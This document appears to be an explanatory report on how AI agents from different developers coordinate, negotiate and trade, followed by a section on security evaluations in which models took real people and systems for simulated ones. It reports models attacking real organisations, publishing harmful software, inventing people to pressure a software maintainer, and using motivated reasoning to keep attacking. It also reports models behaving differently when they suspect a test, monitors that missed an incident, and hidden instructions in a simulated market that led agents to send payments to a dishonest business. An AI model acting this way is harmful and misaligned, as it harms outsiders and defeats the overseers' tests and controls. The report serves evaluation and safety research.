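The models often signalled anyway, and many mixed pairs scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the lamp on for a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. In its written reasoning, Gemini acknowledged that neither meaning was better, while GPT-5.2 called its own interpretation the natural one. Gemini used its convention consistently, so it did well when paired with copies of itself.

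More capable models were not reliably better. Qwen3-14B removed the wall, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the lamp on for both animals, so Bob learned nothing from it. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. Knowing the partner did not help either. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with a copy of itself, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and in the rest it turned the lamp on regardless of the animal.

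This game is designed to offer no good reason to prefer one signal, and mixed pairs do better in other games. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested language models in Hanabi, the card game in which self-play agents from separate training runs played so badly together. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points when playing with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams scored in between, although this evidence is preliminary. Language models probably share more conventions than agents trained from scratch because they learn from much of the same human writing.

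Agents built on different models can do better together than copies of one model. In the most competitive negotiations in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini reached a joint efficiency of 79.8%. Two copies of the same model reached only 68.2% or 63.7%, depending on the model. The advantage shrank when the two sides' goals were more compatible. By contrast, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that most models closed more deals with models from the same series. GPT-4o did so in four of five types of market. Self-play results can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and a developer can't tell which without testing the two agents together.

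An AI agent's behaviour can change completely depending on its partner. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), four models played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. When any of them played with the fourth, an eight-billion-parameter model that usually defected, both ended up defecting. Defection is a sensible response to a defector, but tests using only the larger models would not have shown that they defect.

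The same study included a bargaining game in which each player preferred a different outcome. In eleven of the twelve pairings, the models mostly or always settled on the outcome that favoured the player in the first seat. That outcome was also first on the list of options, so the models' apparent solution to the equilibrium selection problem may have depended on the order of the list, which another developer could change.

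Agents can also reach a deal but lose value by taking too long. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained as buyers and suppliers and agreed in 98% to 99% of negotiations. They took about three rounds, while ideal bargainers would have needed one or two. Their deals captured about 95% of the possible gains before counting the cost of delay, and about 66% after.

Larger groups can also be hard to predict. *Machine Spirits* (2026) simulated a market for a financial asset. Markets behaved consistently when every trader ran on the same model, but when six traders ran on six different models, results varied widely across 50 runs with the same line-up. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) used language models to repeat classic economic experiments in which people buy and sell by calling out prices. Human traders quickly find the price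 that balances supply and demand. The language models reached it more slowly or not at all, and their trading decisions differed between model families.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft in which customers' agents search for businesses, talk to the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants certain items and features, such as particular dishes from a Mexican restaurant with parking.

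A customer gains the value of the order minus its price, but the order has value only if it matches everything the customer wants. If the dishes cost $20 on average, the researchers set their value at twice that, $40. A customer who wants parking gains $22 by paying $18 at a restaurant that has it, but loses $15 by paying $15 at one that doesn't. An agent therefore has to ask about parking before it takes the cheapest offer.

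When the search tool found the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, going from three results to 100 lowered customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

The models also tended to accept the first offer they received. In tests with three offers, they chose the first 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, at its best, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

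A business that learned that customers' agents don't compare offers would spend money on faster replies instead of better food. If the agents later began to compare offers, that investment would lose its value. The simulation didn't include such changes because neither side learned from earlier sales.

Some businesses also tried to manipulate the customers' agents with fake awards, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all the payments to the dishonest business. These models are old, and newer ones may resist better. But the differences between them matter to an honest business too, since a competitor's trick may work on agents from one developer and not on those from another. Bansal and colleagues report results one model at a time, so they do not show what happens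 when agents from several developers share the market.

### How many tests certification would need

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether agents from different developers deal with each other safely. With n systems, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three, so ten systems form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. If each system changes four times a year, there are 40 updates, and testing each updated system with the nine others requires 360 pairwise tests a year.

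| Systems | Pairs | Groups of three | Pairings to retest each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 360 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,520 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 9,800 |

If all ten developers released their updates on the same four days, 180 tests would be enough, because each test would cover two new versions at once. But a model may behave differently as a buyer and as a seller, and testing both arrangements doubles the number. Retesting groups of three as well would add 1,440 tests a year.

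Each test also needs many runs, since the mixed market in *Machine Spirits* gave very different results each time. At 50 runs per pairing, 360 pairings would take 18,000 runs. This is a lot of work but feasible, because computers can run short negotiations automatically. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), for example, used markets of 24 traders split evenly between two models, and its fourteen models could form 91 pairs. But these studies concern models that researchers can already use. A developer that wants to test an update before release also needs the updates its rivals are about to release.

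Testing only a sample of pairs would save effort but could easily miss a problem. If one of the 45 pairs fails badly, a tester who picks ten at random has a 78% chance of missing it. The sample would still help estimate how common failures are.

### What developers could do about it

A trusted tester could hold every developer's current system, test them in pairs and report only the results, so developers would not have to show each other their code. The Concordia organisers did something similar on a small scale when they ran the best teams' agents together. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's released models, but these examined how each company's models behaved, not how their agents would bargain with each other. A permanent service that tests rivals' unreleased agents together would go much further than either of these.

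Such a service would have to limit how often developers could submit agents. Otherwise, a developer could keep adjusting a negotiator, as in the attack on KataGo, until it got the best deal it could from a rival's negotiator.

Developers already use shared protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol standardises how agents connect to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent standardises how they exchange messages. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, uses digitally signed "mandates" for purchases made by agents. These protocols help agents understand messages and check payments, but they do not determine which offer is fair. The coordination messages between aircraft do more, because they specify which manoeuvre the other system should avoid.

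Hayler and colleagues tried a different kind of protocol, in which every model received the same written principles for coordinating with an unknown partner. In the lamp game, the models then consistently removed the wall and scored 5. The principles also improved results in several other games, and an automatically generated version could outperform the handwritten one. This method takes little effort and is promising when everyone wants the same outcome. In the bargaining game, the developers would first have to agree on what the principles should say about fairness, and each would prefer a version that favours its own side.

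Limits on behaviour do not require anyone to predict the other agent. A marketplace could make customers' agents wait for three offers before accepting one, which would remove much of the advantage of replying first. Bansal and colleagues suggest keeping people in control of high-stakes purchases. Limits can also break a deadlock. If both agents in the bargaining game had to toss a coin after ten failed rounds, they would average 30 and 15 points over the next ten rounds instead of 0. But a limit that stops an agent from doing harm does not ensure that it reaches a deal. Bansal and colleagues also did not test these rules in their market.

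Monitoring after release covers the systems that actually interact, as often as they do in practice, including any that have learned from each other. It also reveals problems that nobody thought to simulate. Akbir mentions the stock market's flash crash and the feedback loop between Amazon booksellers' prices as failures that are hard to simulate in advance. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices move too quickly, which limits the damage while people find out what happened.

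When agents from different developers interact, each developer may have only its own side of the record. If a buyer's agent walks away from a deal, the seller's agent may have been unreasonable, or the buyer's agent may have been, and the developers would have to compare their agents' private instructions to find out. Developers also learn little from monitoring about encounters that almost never happen. Clifton proposed that developers train their systems together for rare, high-stakes encounters, but this depends on rivals trusting each other enough to take part.

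## Security tests in which models took real people for simulated ones

*Simulation awareness* is a model's stated or inferred belief that its surroundings, or the people in them, are simulated. A large language model may write in its reasoning that a customer, a colleague or a website looks fake, and then act on that belief. KataGo forms no belief about whether its opponent is a person or a copy of itself.

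A model may recognise a simulated person as fake and behave differently from how it would in real use, which makes the test misleading. It may also mistake a real person for part of the test and harm them.

Suppose a model attacks 30% of the targets it believes are simulated and 2% of those it believes are real. In a test where it believes 90% of its targets are simulated, it attacks 27.2% of them. In deployment, if it mistakes 1% of real targets for simulated ones, it attacks about 2.3%. The attack rate in the test is about twelve times the rate in deployment, even if the simulated people behave exactly as real ones would. But if something convinces the model that a real setting is simulated, it attacks 30% of the real people there.

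### What Anthropic found in July

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of those runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

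The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests. Anthropic had also left out its usual safeguards against misuse, since the tests measure what a model can do without them.

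The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The company was real, but in two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | The internet might be real, but was probably simulated | Continued |
| Internal research model | The targets were simulated, until it recognised a real company | Stopped |

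Mythos 5 published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year. When automated security scanners began installing the software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise. Almost any real response would have fit this theory, because a good simulation would include realistic responses.

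Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Anthropic noted that only the newest model had stopped, but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

This caution was justified. In a longer analysis published in September, Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where it had recognised the real company, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but its good behaviour in the original run was probably lucky. The analysis also added a fourth incident, from January, bringing the total to seven runs.

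### How far the false prompt explains the attacks

Anthropic's first reading is more plausible than it may seem, because builders of security exercises include realistic details on purpose. A lifelike target therefore doesn't prove that a model has left the exercise. Suppose the prompt leads a model to put the odds at 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation. It then sees something, perhaps a genuine security certificate, that is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a replica. A simulation is still about 91% likely. A second such sign lowers the probability to about 50%, and a third to 9%.

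This calculation is too simple because it treats the signs as independent. Someone who had copied one part of the internet well would probably have copied other parts well too. Even so, the false prompt is a much better excuse for a model's early steps than for its later ones, and Mythos 5's run lasted about 1,880 actions.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real, Anthropic showed the results from the run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted the evidence this way in only 1% of its actions. The comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies did not see the prompt saying that everything was simulated.

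The results of a second experiment are harder to explain as an innocent mistake. Anthropic replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the evidence. If a false belief had been the main cause of the attacks, weakening it should have reduced them.

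The belief still mattered to some extent. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target because it was reachable from the exercise and shared a name with the fictional company. It attacked much less often in replays with clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

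By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had named motivated reasoning, a willingness to take harmful actions, and poor operational security as causes. In September, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

### The UK institute's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer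 refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so being falsely told that they were isolated cannot explain what they did. The set-up still contributed, because nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. But models also took such actions in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge.

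In November, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the attempt on the software project. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its harmful code. They removed words such as "persona", which wrongly implied that real people were simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

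The researchers then either asked a model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise, or let it continue the task for up to 50 turns while another language model simulated the outside world. Each model completed 25 continuations at each of nine levels of added information, for a total of 225.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the other six models in the main comparison, five also frequently attacked in situations where they said that this would harm real people, while the sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked.

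The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A direct question may also prompt a model to consider something it would have ignored while working. Across models, 11% to 57% of the runs where the attack continued included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's answers about harm to predict what it will do.

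The models resumed an attack that was already under way, which probably made them more likely to continue. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder about which systems were in scope came last, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The continuations were simulated, and some models may have continued because they noticed this.

### Bad reasons for thinking a person simulated

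Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of invalid reason that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The table shows how often some of them appeared in Mythos 5's answers:

| Reason given | Share of answers | Why it is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains instructions for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human programmers use such assistants |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | So do the profiles of many real people |
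| The maintainer invites feedback or contributions | 49% | This is common in public software projects |
| A real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider | 17% | It assumes that the exercise had authorised the attack |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

In its fourth reason, Mythos 5 used an ethical rule to conclude that the maintainer must be simulated. The rule should have led the model to leave the maintainer alone.

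Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons more often than less capable models from the same developer, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of *motivated reasoning*, in which the conclusion a model needs for its task influences how it interprets the evidence. They suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was invalid, but they did not have enough information about the training to test this.

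The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so the only possible mistaken conclusion was that the maintainer was simulated. Researchers may also be less likely to notice a bad argument when its conclusion is true. Repeating the test with a simulated maintainer would show whether models also give bad reasons for thinking that a person is real. Mythos 5's behaviour strengthens the case for motivated reasoning, because it continued even after the researchers had supplied ample evidence that the maintainer was real.

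Anthropic's original explanation and the one based on motivated reasoning can both be partly right. The false prompt gave the models a reason to think their attacks were harmless, and motivated reasoning helped Mythos 5 keep believing this. An accurate prompt might have prevented some of the attacks, but AISI's results give little reason to think it would have prevented them all.

### When a model knows that the test is fake

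Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because its simulation awareness was too high for them to trust the results. They included it in a second study, in which eight models worked through 100 simulated security challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and how often it stated that its tools were returning invented results:

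| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Said tool results were invented |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

A model that thinks its targets are fake may behave worse than usual. GPT-6 Astra was right that the results were invented, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack real people. The rates for newer Anthropic models may be too low, because these models often suspected that the challenge was a test of their alignment, and a model that thinks its behaviour is being judged may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement after Mythos 5 comes from better alignment.

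*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. The model correctly found some errors in the simulation and sometimes cited them to justify attacking. But it also wrongly claimed that a 64-character code had only 63 characters and was therefore fake. It often called the same target both real and simulated at different points in a single run, and it sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real.

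GPT-6 Astra was also inconsistent about the simulated user. In the ten scenarios most likely to produce attacks, it asked the user for permission in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was automated.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated, and OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of the internal use it examined. It is sensible to treat such behaviour as a warning sign, but the 32% is not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra would attack in use.

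### Making simulated people more convincing

Many of these tests use a tool called Petri, in which one language model, the auditor, writes the messages from simulated people and invents the results of the tested model's actions. Another model then judges the conversation. Souly and colleagues reduced errors by letting the auditor use software for calculations it often got wrong, and by having it replace a response when the tested model noticed a mistake.

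Researchers measure realism in two main ways. They count how often the tested model says it might be in a test, which misses any suspicion it doesn't write down. They also show another language model, the judge, one audit and one record of real use, and ask which is more realistic. The share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit is the *realism win rate*. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. This is a harsh test, because a model in use has no real conversation to compare with its own.

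In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried having the auditor revise each message or tool result before sending it. The auditor drafts four versions, a copy of the tested model criticises each one, and the auditor revises them. The process repeats once. Copies of the tested model then choose the version that looks most like real use.

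| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate with revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The improvement is real but leaves a large gap, especially for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The tested model also supplied the criticism, chose the drafts and judged the win rate, so some of the gain may come from matching that model's idea of realism. However, separate judges found that the models voiced less suspicion, though GPT-5.5 had voiced very little to begin with.

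Ahlqvist and colleagues also placed the tested models inside the software that programmers use to run coding agents, so the instructions and tools matched real use. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate in coding audits from 9% to 21%, but four other models gained at most about three percentage points. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

More realistic audits also strayed from the behaviour they were meant to test. An auditor may make a conversation more natural by removing the temptation or pressure that the tester wanted to study. This happened most with GPT-5.5, which took the audit's purpose into account in its criticism only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8.

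In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut a real programmer's session partway through and let a simulated user continue it for up to three exchanges, instead of inventing the whole conversation. These audits had a win rate of 42%, against 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits written from scratch. The tested models voiced possible suspicion five times in 900 audits, compared with once in 100 real sessions.

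This is the most convincing result of the three methods, but the judge read the real part of each session along with the simulated part, which must have helped the simulated part seem real. The comparison also used only ten original sessions. The simulated user had little time to make mistakes in three exchanges, while simulated customers have to stay convincing for a whole conversation.

To make audits more realistic, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave auditors a real software project to draw on when testing whether models would cheat on impossible coding tasks. In the two pairings of auditor and tested model that had shown much cheating, average cheating scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 on a scale of 1 to 10. The lower scores might be more accurate, or the auditors might have created fewer temptations to cheat. The realism ratings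 could not distinguish between these explanations, because most were already high and the judges agreed only weakly.

### The cost of realism

A test is a better guide to how a model will behave in use if the model can't distinguish simulated people from real ones. But such a model also can't recognise a real person who becomes involved by accident. Suppose a model has accurate information that 999 of every 1,000 security exercises it receives are simulated, and that the simulations are perfect. Whatever it observes, it should assign a 99.9% probability to the people around it being simulated, even in the one exercise where they are real.

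Making the simulation obvious would protect those people, but it would bring back the doubts about GPT-6 Astra's results. A model that left outsiders alone whether or not it thought they were real would avoid the problem. GPT-6 Astra often wrote that it should treat its surroundings as real, but it did not consistently do so.

Clear instructions help. When Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", GPT-6 Astra completed attacks in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. Permission to stop may help too. Anthropic's research model began searching for other targets after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point and allowed the model to end a broken exercise, the model did so within four turns every time.

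Four attacks in 49 runs would still be far too many if the people were real, so testers also need barriers that don't depend on the model's judgement. AISI is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is not enough. Anthropic found that one such monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on the model's reasoning, it also treated the environment as simulated.

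Network controls also make tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access so that models could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. If testers block that access, they have to simulate more of the outside world, and each simulated website or person gives the model another chance to notice that the test is fake.
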